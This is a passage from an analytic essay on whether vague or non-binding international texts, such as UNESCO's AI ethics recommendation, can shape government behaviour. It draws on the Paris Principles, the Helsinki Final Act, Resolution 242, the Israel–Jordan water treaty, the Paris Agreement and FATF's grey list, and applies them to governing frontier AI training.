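Dozens of smaller countries can take up UNESCO's recommendation while very little progress is made on frontier AI, so their uptake is compatible with Chatham House's description of AI governance as deadlocked. Officials in Santiago or Dhaka can make good use of UNESCO's advice while the United States and China refuse to limit their developers. Because those two countries are rivals, each has a reason to avoid a restriction that the other might ignore, and a readiness assessment does not remove that reason.

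At UNESCO's fourth AI ethics forum, held in Riyadh in September 2026, the organisation's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace" (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). Almost five years after the recommendation was adopted, the forum was still discussing how to put its principles into practice. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority, wanted countries to share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. This is close to the compromise in paragraph 65, except that Alghamdi's version, as Xinhua reported it, did not put human rights first.

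On the forum's opening day, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and an AI ethics research centre announced a joint declaration calling for stronger international cooperation on the "ethical, safe and sustainable" development and deployment of AI, as reported in allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026). This central appeal is much less specific than the ban on social scoring that UNESCO's members accepted in 2021, whereas supporters of ambiguous wording hope that governments will later replace it with something more precise.

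## What happened to vague clauses in other international agreements?

UNESCO's recommendation is only five years old, so older agreements are better evidence of how often governments later act on a vague clause or replace it with a clearer one. In the most careful study of the question, governments mostly ignored flexible clauses. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the strongest counterexample, while two texts from the Middle East show how a dispute can return after diplomats use vague wording to avoid it.

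### Do vague clauses fail because they are vague?

Even if governments follow vague clauses less often than clear ones, the wording may not be the cause. Diplomats tend to write vaguely where states disagree most, and states might have done little on those subjects however the clauses were worded.

Governments can carry out vague clauses less often than clear ones even when the wording has no effect. Suppose a set of agreements contains 50 clauses asking for easy changes and 50 asking for hard ones, and governments carry out 80% of the easy clauses and 30% of the hard ones, however they are worded. Diplomats write 40 of the easy clauses clearly and leave 10 vague, but write only 10 of the hard clauses clearly and leave 40 vague. Governments will then carry out 35 of the 50 clear clauses (70%) and 20 of the 50 vague ones (40%). An observer might blame the wording for this gap of 30 percentage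 points, although it arises because more of the vague clauses ask for hard changes.

This is a selection problem. To avoid it, researchers need an agreement whose drafters chose firm or flexible wording for reasons unrelated to how hard each clause would be to carry out. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines one that nearly meets this condition.

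### The Paris Principles

The Paris Principles are a non-binding text that asks every country to set up a national human rights institution, an independent public body that may investigate abuses and advise on laws. About 50 people from 35 countries met in Paris in October 1991 to discuss these institutions. Few governments took part, because hardly anyone expected the meeting to produce a text. Four representatives of institutions in Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines privately wrote a draft, and the meeting adopted it without debate on the third and last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in December 1993, without a vote.

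Governments therefore had almost no opportunity to weaken the parts they would find difficult. The drafters also knew little about institutions outside their own regions. Latin America's human rights ombudsmen were barely represented, and one participant recalled that the drafters, working before Google, did not know Spain's version existed. Largely for that reason, several features typical of ombudsmen were weakly worded or missing.

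Linos and Pegram recorded whether the institutions of 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. The Principles firmly recommend eight of them, such as the power to start an investigation without waiting for a complaint. They recommend another nine flexibly, using vague terms, options or conditions. These nine include the power to hear individual complaints. The Principles omit the remaining five, such as protecting the institution's leaders from dismissal without cause.

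The two researchers then checked whether the firm clauses covered safeguards that were easier to adopt anyway. Institutions created before the meeting had 63% of the firmly recommended safeguards and 64% of the flexible ones, so the two groups were about equally familiar. The minutes show about as much controversy over one group as the other. Experts surveyed later rated the two groups almost equally difficult to implement, and the firm ones slightly more important. None of these checks is conclusive, and the experts already knew the Principles when they answered, but together the checks make this kind of selection a poor explanation for the results.

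Of the 107 countries, 71 created their institution after the Paris meeting. These new institutions had a 55% chance of including a safeguard that the Principles omitted, and a 74% chance of including one that the Principles firmly recommended. Safeguards recommended in flexible wording were no more likely to be included than omitted ones. Firm wording was associated with the largest increase in authoritarian states, from 42% to 81%, compared with 60% to 73% in democracies.

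Linos and Pegram also compared institutions created before and after the meeting:

| Regime and wording | Chance of inclusion before Paris | Chance after Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states, firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states, flexible | 64% | 44% |

They consider this comparison more tentative because the countries in the two periods are different and only 30 authoritarian states had enough data to include. The fall from 64% to 44% also does not show that a flexible clause is worse than no clause, because safeguards that the Principles omitted became rarer in authoritarian states too, although that fall was not statistically significant. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that authoritarian governments wanted a respectable institution but not a powerful one, so they supplied the features that outsiders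 could easily check and fewer of the others.

Chile's government used a flexible clause in the Paris Principles, which were meant to raise standards, to justify a human rights institution weaker than the regional norm. Before the government created the institution in 2009, human rights advocates wanted it to hear individual complaints. A government minister, Antonio Viera-Gallo, replied that under the Principles this power was not indispensable. The UN's regional human rights representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without the power, but the government left it out. Chile's president could still say that the law strictly followed the Principles.

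One of the study's results is encouraging for the UNESCO approach. A non-binding text written in three days changed how governments designed public institutions, even governments with good reason to dislike those institutions. Linos and Pegram suspect that grading helped. The institutions' own network gave an "A" to those with all the firmly recommended features. The grade brought only status and speaking rights in some UN bodies, and no foreign aid seems to have depended directly on it.

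The study is less direct evidence about ambiguous wording, because it mainly compares required features with optional ones. The Principles mostly mark firm recommendations with "shall" and flexible ones with "may". An optional clause lets a government do nothing, but a clause with two meanings, such as "competent review", still requires it to do something. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against caveats. Linos and Pegram also think their finding about flexible clauses might not apply to texts that governments negotiate carefully, since governments may feel more committed to those.

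The researchers also found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner if the firm clauses had been looser. They thought the wording made little difference in most of the other countries without institutions, because of obstacles such as civil war or brutal dictatorship.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European state signed the Helsinki Final Act, a compromise text, on 1 August 1975. According to *The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001), the Act's human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communism in Eastern Europe.

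The Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders and to stay out of the internal affairs of communist states. Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and on contact between people across the divide. West Germany also wanted to keep peaceful reunification possible. Each side got its principles into the text:

| Subject | What the Soviet bloc wanted | What Western states wanted |
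|---|---|---|
| Borders | Frontiers are inviolable | States may change frontiers peacefully and by agreement |
| Internal affairs | No intervention, direct or indirect | Respect for human rights, including freedom of thought and religion |
| National law | Each state determines its own laws | In doing so, it conforms with its duties under international law |

States were to apply the Final Act's ten principles equally and interpret each in light of the others, which is an almost pure example of hybrid wording. LeBlanc (2002), in *The Helsinki Effect*, a review with the same title as Thomas's book, points out that non-intervention and human rights appeared to contradict each other. Most people at the time assumed that non-intervention would take precedence.

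The word "intervention" was also ambiguous. Soviet officials treated foreign criticism of their human rights record as intervention, while Western governments took the word to mean coercion. Under the Western reading, a diplomat could name political prisoners in a speech without violating the principle of non-intervention.

Dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act much sooner than Soviet leaders expected. It confirmed people's right to know and act on their rights, and asked governments to publish the whole document, which Soviet newspapers did. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other activists founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document violations. In January 1977, the founders of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the Final Act alongside two UN human rights treaties that their government had ratified. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, which gave dissidents'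 reports an audience abroad.

The Helsinki signatories had also agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977. The American delegation raised individual cases there, and the Soviet delegation called this interference. The closing document contained almost nothing new on human rights, but it set a date for another meeting, in Madrid in 1980. That meeting lasted until 1983 and added some commitments, for example on religious freedom and trade unions. At the third meeting, held in Vienna and concluded in January 1989, states accepted much more detailed duties, including a duty to answer each other's questions about human rights cases. The human rights commitments did become more precise, but this took more than 13 years and a change of Soviet leadership.

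In the meantime, the Soviet authorities severely punished people who took the text literally. Police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. By September 1982, the authorities had imprisoned or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the rest dissolved it.

Thomas credits the Final Act with changing the agenda of East–West relations and giving opposition groups a common platform. Both claims are plausible, since activists in several countries cited the same document and Soviet diplomats had to keep attending meetings where others discussed human rights. It is much harder to say how much these effects contributed to the collapse of communism. The Soviet economy was also failing, and Mikhail Gorbachev decided not to use force to keep Eastern Europe's governments in power. Without those developments, the Helsinki movements might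 have remained small and persecuted.

Helsinki is also a weaker argument for vague wording than it first appears. Abbott and colleagues rated the Final Act as fairly precise. The ambiguity lay mainly in how its principles fitted together, and the dissidents relied on one of the clearer ones. Jailing people for praying is hard to reconcile with freedom of religion, whatever one's view of non-intervention. The case therefore supports putting clear but competing norms in one text rather than making each norm vague.

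### Security Council Resolution 242

In the June 1967 war, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. That November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It also called for every state in the area to be able to live in peace within "secure and recognized boundaries".

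The dispute over UN Security Council Resolution 242 is about the missing word "the" before "territories". Other drafts calling for withdrawal from "all the territories" had failed to win enough support. Israel argued that the adopted text let it keep some land and settle the borders through negotiation. Arab states argued that it required full withdrawal, because the preamble declares it inadmissible to acquire territory by war. The French version, "des territoires occupés", most naturally means "from the occupied territories", which supports the Arab reading.

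Everyone on the Council knew about the disagreement. Before the vote, India's delegate said that India understood the text to require withdrawal from all the territories. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had drafted the resolution, declined to endorse any interpretation of it. Like Russia's and Iran's notes at UNESCO, India's statement recorded the country's interpretation without settling what the text meant.

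The resolution also left open whether withdrawal or peace should come first. The UN sent an envoy, Gunnar Jarring, to promote an agreement, but the Council set no deadline. In 1971, Jarring asked Egypt and Israel for matching commitments. Egypt said it was ready for a peace agreement, while Israel refused to return to the lines of June 1967. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria went to war to recover their land.

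Resolution 242 was still useful, because Egypt and Israel accepted it as the basis for the Camp David accords of 1978. Their 1979 peace treaty, unlike the resolution, set out Israel's withdrawal from Sinai with a map and a timetable. Israel completed the withdrawal by April 1982, except for a small disputed area at Taba, which arbitrators awarded to Egypt in 1988.

Elsewhere, the open wording has favoured Israel, which held the land and has kept the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem has grown from almost none in 1967 to about half a million, and each year of argument made a full withdrawal harder. A vaguely worded limit on training frontier models could have the same weakness, because a developer could finish training a model while governments debate what the clause means.

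The wording was only partly to blame for this. The United States would not have supported a text that clearly required full withdrawal, and Israel would not have obeyed one. The realistic alternative in 1967 was probably no resolution, and that would probably not have improved the chances of an early settlement for the territories.

### Water between Israel and Jordan

Israel and Jordan included an annex on water in their peace treaty of October 1994. Unlike UNESCO's recommendation, the treaty is binding. The annex contains both exact quantities and vague clauses, which allows a comparison of how each fared under the same two governments.

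Jordan wanted Israel to recognize its water rights, while Israel wanted to agree on quantities without accepting a principle that might support larger claims later. *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries* (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein) recounts how the negotiators settled on the phrase "rightful allocations". Jordan could tell its public that it had secured its rights, and Israel could say that those rights were only what the agreement's annex specified.

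Itay Fischhendler, a geographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concluded in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008) that the negotiators had deliberately put several kinds of ambiguity into the treaty. Some let each government present the deal favourably at home, and others let the parties adjust the allocations in a crisis without renegotiating. *The Yarmouk Tributary to the Jordan River I* (Zeitoun, Abdallah et al., 2019) cites Fischhendler's finding that counts of the water Israel had conceded ranged from 35 million cubic metres a year, in the most extreme Israeli count, to 245 million in the most extreme Jordanian one.

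Four of the annex's clauses, reproduced in *Water for the Future* (National Academy of Sciences, 1999), worked out as follows. Quantities are in millions of cubic metres a year.

| Subject | Wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's own share of the Yarmouk River | Israel pumps 25 | Israel has used about 16 locally |
| Seasonal exchange | Israel pumps another 20 in winter and returns 20 to Jordan in summer | Israel has sent about 19 to its main lake for storage; the return came into dispute in drought |
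| Additional drinking water | The two states "shall cooperate in finding sources" for 50 | Jordan got about 25 |
| Excess floodwater | Both states may use it | Only Israel has done so |

The pumping figures and the finding about floodwater come from Zeitoun and colleagues, who warn that the records are unreliable. The figures still suggest that Israel kept roughly to its numerical pumping limits. The floodwater clause gave both states an equal right on paper, but Israel had a reservoir and pumps to use it. Zeitoun and colleagues call this an apparent breach but concede that the point is debatable, because Jordan could in theory use the water one day.

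The clause on additional water did not say where the 50 million cubic metres would come from or who would pay. A joint committee was supposed to produce a plan within a year but missed the deadline. Jordan wanted the water from the Sea of Galilee, Israel's main reservoir. Israel replied that the treaty didn't require this and that Jordan would have to pay the full cost. According to *What constitutes an equitable water share* (Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues, 2019), the open clause helped both countries ratify the treaty but then led to a "mini-crisis". In May 1997, Israel agreed to supply about half the amount until a desalination plant was ready, and more than 20 years later Jordan was still getting half.

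The annex also has no rule for sharing a shortage, which became a problem during a drought. Before the treaty, Israel had often let Jordan take extra water in dry years, and the negotiators thought this cooperation would work even better in peacetime, according to WaterWiki's *Water Conflict and Cooperation/Jordan River Basin Part II*, which draws on a study by two of the negotiators. In March 1999, less than five years after the signing, the Yarmouk was at its lowest level since 1908. Israel had cut its own farmers' water by 25% and said it would have to reduce Jordan's supply as well. Jordanian officials rejected the plan, Kalman (1999) reported in *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty*.

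Accounts of what happened next differ. The negotiators say that Jordan insisted on its allocation, Israel backed down, and Jordan got its full amount. Talozi and colleagues say that the joint committee agreed on temporary terms that changed both countries' allocations. The negotiators had an interest in showing that their treaty worked, but the two accounts may partly describe different stages of the same drought. In the negotiators' account, Jordan won because it could point to an agreed allocation. In Talozi and colleagues' account, the missing rule let the committee adjust the allocations, much as Fischhendler says the drafters intended.

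The relationship survived in both versions, though at some risk. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) found that when politics and water supplies are both unstable, governments stop treating an unclear clause as a technical question about water, and clarifying it becomes much harder. The difficulty also rises unevenly, because a disagreement that passes a certain threshold can escalate into conflict very quickly. Agreeing on a drought rule would have been easier in a wet year, when neither side knew how severe the next drought would be.

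The latest argument is over a 2021 deal to supply Jordan with additional water, according to The Week (2026). One side could let the deal lapse by not renewing it. The New Arab reported that Israel has not supplied the water since November 2025, after its minister Eli Cohen stopped renewing the arrangement.

### What separates the cases?

Four differences seem to matter, although four well-known cases cannot show how much each one contributes.

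| Case | Follow-up | Domestic groups able to use the text | Interpreter | Time before the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Principles | Grading by a network of institutions | Human rights advocates | The same network | Years, in many countries |
| Helsinki | Meetings, each setting the next date | Dissidents | None | About two years to the first review |
| Resolution 242 | An envoy, with no deadline | Few with influence over the decision | None for decades | None |
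| Israel–Jordan water | A committee with one early deadline | Few | The committee, if both sides agreed | Less than five years |

Scheduled follow-up helped at Helsinki because a government could not drop the subject without leaving a process it valued. The Soviet Union stayed partly because the same process confirmed the borders it cared about. The water annex also had a deadline, but the committee missed it without consequences. A follow-up meeting probably needs to offer each side something it would lose by leaving.

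Domestic groups can press a government between meetings if the text contains something definite to cite. The Helsinki groups had such a text, while the advocates in Chile had only an optional clause on complaints, which the minister used against them. The ambiguity in the water treaty instead helped each government reassure people at home who might otherwise have objected, and domestic critics are unlikely to get much use later from a clause written to keep them quiet.

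An interpreter can settle the meaning of a vague clause only if the parties cannot veto its answer. Israel and Jordan each had a veto in their joint water committee, so it could not settle a meaning that either of them rejected. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2024 that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, but this came more than 56 years after the Security Council adopted Resolution 242, and the court relied mainly on wider rules of international law. The Helsinki Final Act had no interpreter, but activists and diplomats had years to argue for their reading of it before communist governments began to fall.

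Having enough time before a dispute arises may be the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI. When the Security Council voted on Resolution 242, the disputed situation already existed, so delay immediately helped one side. Leading developers are already training frontier models, and a government could face its first argument about an ambiguous limit within months of accepting it. A clause about a capability that no model has yet shown would leave more time, but governments might also find it easier to agree on a clear rule before they know whose developer will reach that capability first.

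Selection bias also affects these comparisons. States with a strong common interest may be more willing to schedule reviews or accept an interpreter, so that interest could explain both the procedure and the good result. People also remember Helsinki because of what happened in 1989, and pay less attention to vague texts that nobody used. The Paris Principles are the comparison least affected by this problem, because their drafters had very little chance to match the wording to the difficulty of the task, and their flexible clauses had no detectable effect.

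## Can a state be held to a non-binding, ambiguous text?

A government accused of ignoring a text like UNESCO's recommendation can reply that the text is voluntary, so departing from it broke no law. If the relevant clause is ambiguous, the government can also reply that it never departed from it. Critics have to answer each reply separately.

Suppose a developer uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model after its own engineers have approved the safety plan. If its government had accepted a voluntary clause requiring approval by an outside evaluator, the developer would clearly have failed to follow it, but this would not be illegal. If the government had instead ratified a treaty requiring "competent review", a breach would be illegal, but the government could argue that the engineers were competent. If it had accepted a voluntary clause requiring "competent review", it could argue both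 that the engineers were competent and that the clause was not binding.

A non-binding text can acquire legal force in several ways, but most of them work badly when the text is ambiguous.

### A public promise

A government can bind itself under international law by making a public promise. In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In several statements between June and October 1974, the French president and two of his ministers announced that France would stop testing in the atmosphere. On 20 December 1974, the court held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France.

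The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on this ruling for ten guiding principles. Under these principles, a state's promise may be spoken or written, but it must show an intention to be bound and come from someone with authority, such as a head of state or foreign minister. It creates an obligation only if it is "stated in clear and specific terms", and if its scope is in doubt, it must be read narrowly. The state cannot revoke the promise arbitrarily, but may be able to withdraw it if circumstances change fundamentally.

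Ambiguity may therefore prevent a promise from binding a state at all, and if the promise does bind, the state gets the benefit of the narrower reading. If a president promised "competent review", a court would probably require nothing stricter than self-review. UNESCO's recommendation has the further problem that states agreed to apply it "on a voluntary basis", which is nearly the opposite of intending to be bound.

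Courts are also cautious about finding such promises. In two cases in 1986, the International Court of Justice refused to infer a legal undertaking from official statements. In April 1995, the five main nuclear powers gave assurances to other states, many of which doubted that the assurances were binding. The International Law Commission thought the wording justified their doubts.

Even a clear promise binds a state only to its specific terms. When France resumed nuclear testing underground in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the old case. The court refused, because France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere.

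A government could still use this route for frontier AI by adding a precise promise of its own to an ambiguous text. For example, its president could announce that no company in the country would start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. But the promise would not bind other states unless they clearly accepted it, and a government that expects its rivals to keep training has little reason to go first.

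### Custom

Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them. A statement that binds nobody else can start such a practice. In September 1945, President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf, the seabed off the American coast. Other governments made similar claims, and in 1958 states wrote the idea into a convention. The International Court of Justice later described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

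Thirteen years is fast for a custom to form, and the idea had the unusual advantage that every coastal state stood to gain from it. A custom of restraint in training AI, by contrast, would require the leading countries to give something up.

Ambiguity slows this process because states that read a clause differently will act differently. If some governments license frontier training and others let developers review themselves, the only practice they share is that someone reviews the safety plan. A custom might form around that minimum, but it would add little to what developers already do.

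The "polluter pays" principle is an example of a hedged clause that did not become customary international law. Under the non-binding 1992 Rio Declaration, governments "should endeavour" to make polluters bear the cost of pollution "in principle", with due regard to the public interest and without distorting trade. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice declined to treat the principle as part of the applicable law, finding that states had not accepted it as applying directly between them unless a treaty provided for it.

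Whether states later adopt a clause in a treaty may matter more than how firmly diplomats first worded it. The court did use the precautionary approach as a guide to interpreting the law, although the Rio Declaration also states that approach with caveats. States had put precaution into the UN's climate convention, also in 1992, but had left "polluter pays" out of the climate treaties.

States that consistently object while a custom is forming can usually claim an exemption from it. They could therefore cite recorded concerns, like those of Russia and Iran at UNESCO, as evidence that they objected, even though the recommendation has no legal force.

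### Interpreting a treaty and making national law

A non-binding text can also help to settle what a treaty means. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret the treaty. That agreement need not be a treaty itself, but it must show that the parties agree in substance on the interpretation.

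An ambiguous text will usually fail this test on the points that matter. If governments accept the words "competent review" because each reads them differently, they have not agreed in substance on who may conduct the review. The test also requires a treaty to interpret, and states have not yet concluded one on frontier training. UNESCO's recommendation could at most play a modest part in interpreting other treaties, such as those that protect privacy.

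Ambiguity does least harm at home when a state puts the text into national law. A legislature that wants to fine companies for skipping a "competent review" can define the term in its statute, or leave regulators and courts to do so. But each country can choose its own definition, so one parliament might require licences while another permits self-review, and both could say they had faithfully carried out the same text. Other states would have no right to enforce either law, and each parliament could repeal its own.

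### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The 2015 Paris Agreement is probably the best-known case in which governments and a court later gave open wording a firmer meaning. The treaty is binding, but negotiators made some of its clauses non-binding and others vague, and these two choices had very different consequences.

The argument over binding language nearly wrecked the Paris Agreement on the last day of negotiations. In the supposedly final draft, developed countries "shall" take the lead by adopting absolute, economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. The American delegation refused to accept "shall". Lederman explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (2015) that the word would have created a legal obligation. The delegates apparently thought this would need approval from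 two thirds of the Senate or from both houses of Congress, which they had no prospect of getting.

John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that every earlier draft had used different wording and that somebody had made a mistake. But changing one word in a take-it-or-leave-it text was risky, because other governments wanted changes too. Conference staff eventually read out "should" as a "technical correction", according to Third World Network (2015). Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said "nobody's buying that" about the supposed typing error, according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*.

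The correction removed the sentence's legal force but left it just as clear, so anyone can still check whether a rich country has an absolute target for its whole economy. It is hard to say whether the legal force would have changed what governments did. Lederman quotes the climate lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who thought such questions next to impossible to answer empirically, because researchers would have to vary an agreement's legal form and hold everything else constant.

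### How much discretion did governments keep?

Negotiators treated the countries' own climate plans almost the opposite way. The European Union and small island states wanted governments to be legally bound to achieve their targets, but the United States, China and India opposed this. Under the compromise, each party "shall" prepare a plan and take measures aimed at achieving it. Lawyers call this binding duty to try an obligation of conduct.

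The agreement is much vaguer about what a plan must contain. Each new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Rajamani (2016), in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, read "will" as a strong expectation but not an obligation. Rajamani, a law professor who had worked on the drafting team in Paris, added that the clause was ambiguous about who judges progress, implicitly leaving that to each government.

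In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on states' climate obligations. Some governments argued that the content of their climate plans was entirely up to them. The court rejected this in July 2025. It held that the word "will" in the text on these plans was prescriptive, and that the duty to explain and account for a plan would be meaningless if governments could put anything they liked in it.

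To decide what the plans should together achieve, the court looked at decisions the parties had made after 2015. In the agreement, the parties aim to keep warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts towards a limit of 1.5°C. In 2021 and 2023, they resolved to pursue the 1.5°C limit and encouraged each other to align their targets with it. The court treated these decisions as later agreements under Article 31 and concluded that 1.5°C had become the primary goal.

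The court concluded that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and that each government must do its utmost, given its means and past emissions. Governments must also take measures reasonably capable of achieving their own targets, including measures that affect private companies. The court did not change "should" back to "shall", so a rich country without an economy-wide target would not breach that sentence. It could still breach its general duty to prepare an adequate plan.

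This substantially tightens clauses that many governments had thought they could interpret for themselves, but it has serious limits. The opinion is itself non-binding, though it was unanimous and carries considerable weight, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. The court also gave no formula for dividing the cuts, so if the plans together fall short, each government can say that its own share is adequate and that others are responsible for the missing cuts. The committee that oversees compliance also has to work in a "non-punitive" way.

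The tightening also took almost ten years. The United States, which had fought hardest over the word "shall", left the agreement in January 2026, six months after the opinion. But the court held that some duties apply outside the climate treaties, such as the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and a country that leaves still has these duties.

The court could do this because it had a binding treaty to interpret and was willing to interpret it firmly. The treaty's parties had also kept meeting and had adopted clearer decisions, supported by established climate science. UNESCO's recommendation is not backed by such a treaty, so judges could not turn its "should" into a duty just by reading the text closely.

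The opinion may also make governments more careful about ambiguous wording. Those that accepted "highest possible ambition" because they expected to define it themselves have learned that a court might define it for them. In a future treaty on AI, they might insist on a clause that expressly leaves such definitions to each state.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, gets considerable results from non-binding recommendations. Its recommendations are fairly specific, such as that banks should keep transaction records for at least five years. The recommendations mostly use "should", the word that kept the Paris Agreement from needing approval by Congress, but FATF's assessors treat "should" as "must".

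Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well they work, and rate them in a public report. FATF can then put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list". According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a listed country has committed to an action plan to fix specific deficiencies within agreed timeframes. The plan turns general standards into tasks for one government, so there is less room to argue about what the standards require.

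South Africa took about six years to complete this process. A 2019 assessment found problems with law enforcement and records of who really owns companies, among other things, and an October 2021 report set out 12 shortcomings, according to EWN's *FATF says SA has made significant progress in improving money laundering* (2025). FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2023 and gave it 22 tasks. South Africa had completed 20 by early 2025, as IFC Review reported in *South Africa removed from FATF increased monitoring list* (2025), and had substantially completed the rest by June.

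FATF sent assessors to South Africa at the end of July 2025 to check for themselves that the reforms would last, and removed the country from its greylist on 24 October, according to the South African National Treasury's *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025). The next evaluation is due to end in October 2027, and the Treasury warned that South Africa could go back on the list if its systems had gaps by then.

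The reforms included an act of parliament that tightened several laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, so non-binding standards became binding national law. The president signed the act in December 2022, two months before the listing, which suggests that the threat of listing also had an effect.

### Does the grey list work through money?

Listing seems to be expensive. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, estimated that inflows through banks and capital markets fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. In an economy of $400 billion a year, roughly the size of South Africa's, that would be $1.3–2.6 billion a quarter.

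Part of the study compared flows just before and just after FATF announced its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. But firms can often see that an evaluation is going badly and may withdraw money before the announcement, so this comparison could understate the effect.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that such costs drive reform. Banks and investors treat a country's listing as a warning and restrict its access to capital. Local banks then lobby their government for new laws, according to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

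Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report results that cast doubt on this explanation, though they describe their paper as work in progress. Lost investment can follow a listing without being the reason a government reforms. Officials may care more about the stigma, or about pressure from other governments. This matters for an AI agreement because, if stigma is enough, a respected body might achieve a lot by publishing ratings. If money is essential, somebody has to be willing and able to withhold it.

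According to Morse, the mechanism depends on a credible assessor and on countries that compete for capital. The second condition does not describe the countries with the leading AI developers well. Investors compete to fund American AI companies, and the United States has never been on the grey list. FATF does evaluate large economies, and it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026), but a bad rating does less harm to a country that foreign banks cannot easily do without.

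### What answerability needs

Taken together, these cases suggest that others can hold a government to a text if they have four things:

- **An observable standard.** Outsiders must be able to compare what happened with what the clause requires. Keeping records for five years passes this test, while "highest possible ambition" did not until the court tied it to a temperature.
- **An agreed reader.** Somebody has to decide what the clause means when governments disagree, and the accused government must not be able to veto the answer.
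- **A record.** Others need trustworthy evidence of what the government and its companies did. It also helps to have a record of how each government understood the clause when it accepted it.
- **A cost.** The government must lose something it values, such as investment, technology or its reputation.

A state can be held to a text that has no legal force, as FATF's recommendations show. The Paris Agreement has legal force but attaches no penalty to a weak national climate plan. A binding treaty can still help to provide an agreed interpreter, because courts are more willing to interpret law than voluntary texts.

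UNESCO's recommendation sets a few observable standards, such as testing before release, and governments' reports on themselves provide a partial record of compliance. Like the Helsinki Final Act, it has no agreed body to interpret it, and a government that ignores it faces almost no consequences.

### Who could block the missing parts?

States could try to add whatever is missing after adoption, but some parts are much easier to add than others:

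| Requirement | How states could add it after adoption | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable standard | A later decision that sets numbers or defines terms | Any party, if decisions require consensus |
| Agreed reader | A court or panel that the parties accept | Any party that expects to lose there |
| Record | Reports, inspections and public evidence | The country where training takes place, for evidence from inside data centres |
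| Cost | Withholding trade, finance or technology | Whoever controls the thing to be withheld |

Other governments can impose consequences on a state, and gather some of the evidence about its conduct, without its consent. But they usually need its agreement to set a clear standard and to decide who interprets the text, and an ambiguous clause provides neither. A government that accepted "competent review" because it could read the phrase loosely has good reason to block a stricter definition.

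Other governments could still punish a state under their own reading of the text. But the state would reply that it had never promised what they were punishing it for, and neutral countries might well believe it. The penalty would then look like ordinary pressure from rivals, which governments can apply without any text.

Some organisations can act by majority vote, with no state holding a veto. UNESCO's General Conference could adopt a more precise recommendation on AI by a simple majority, and no state could veto a UN General Assembly request for an opinion from the International Court of Justice. However, an outvoted state could disregard the new recommendation as easily as the old one, and an opinion would help only if the judges found a binding rule to apply.

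States can also consent in advance to later decisions. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the agreed limits on the chemicals it covers, and the new limits bind even the parties that voted against them. Rajamani cites the protocol as an example of a treaty that expressly authorizes later binding decisions. An AI text could name a panel to define "competent review" within two years, but if the text were non-binding, the definition would have no more authority than the text itself.

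But governments would take the panel into account before signing. In the earlier numerical example, two states that expect the same chance of a strict reading both sign only if that chance is between 1/4 and 3/7. The panel's decision would therefore have to be quite uncertain, with the loose reading, which state B wants, somewhat more likely.

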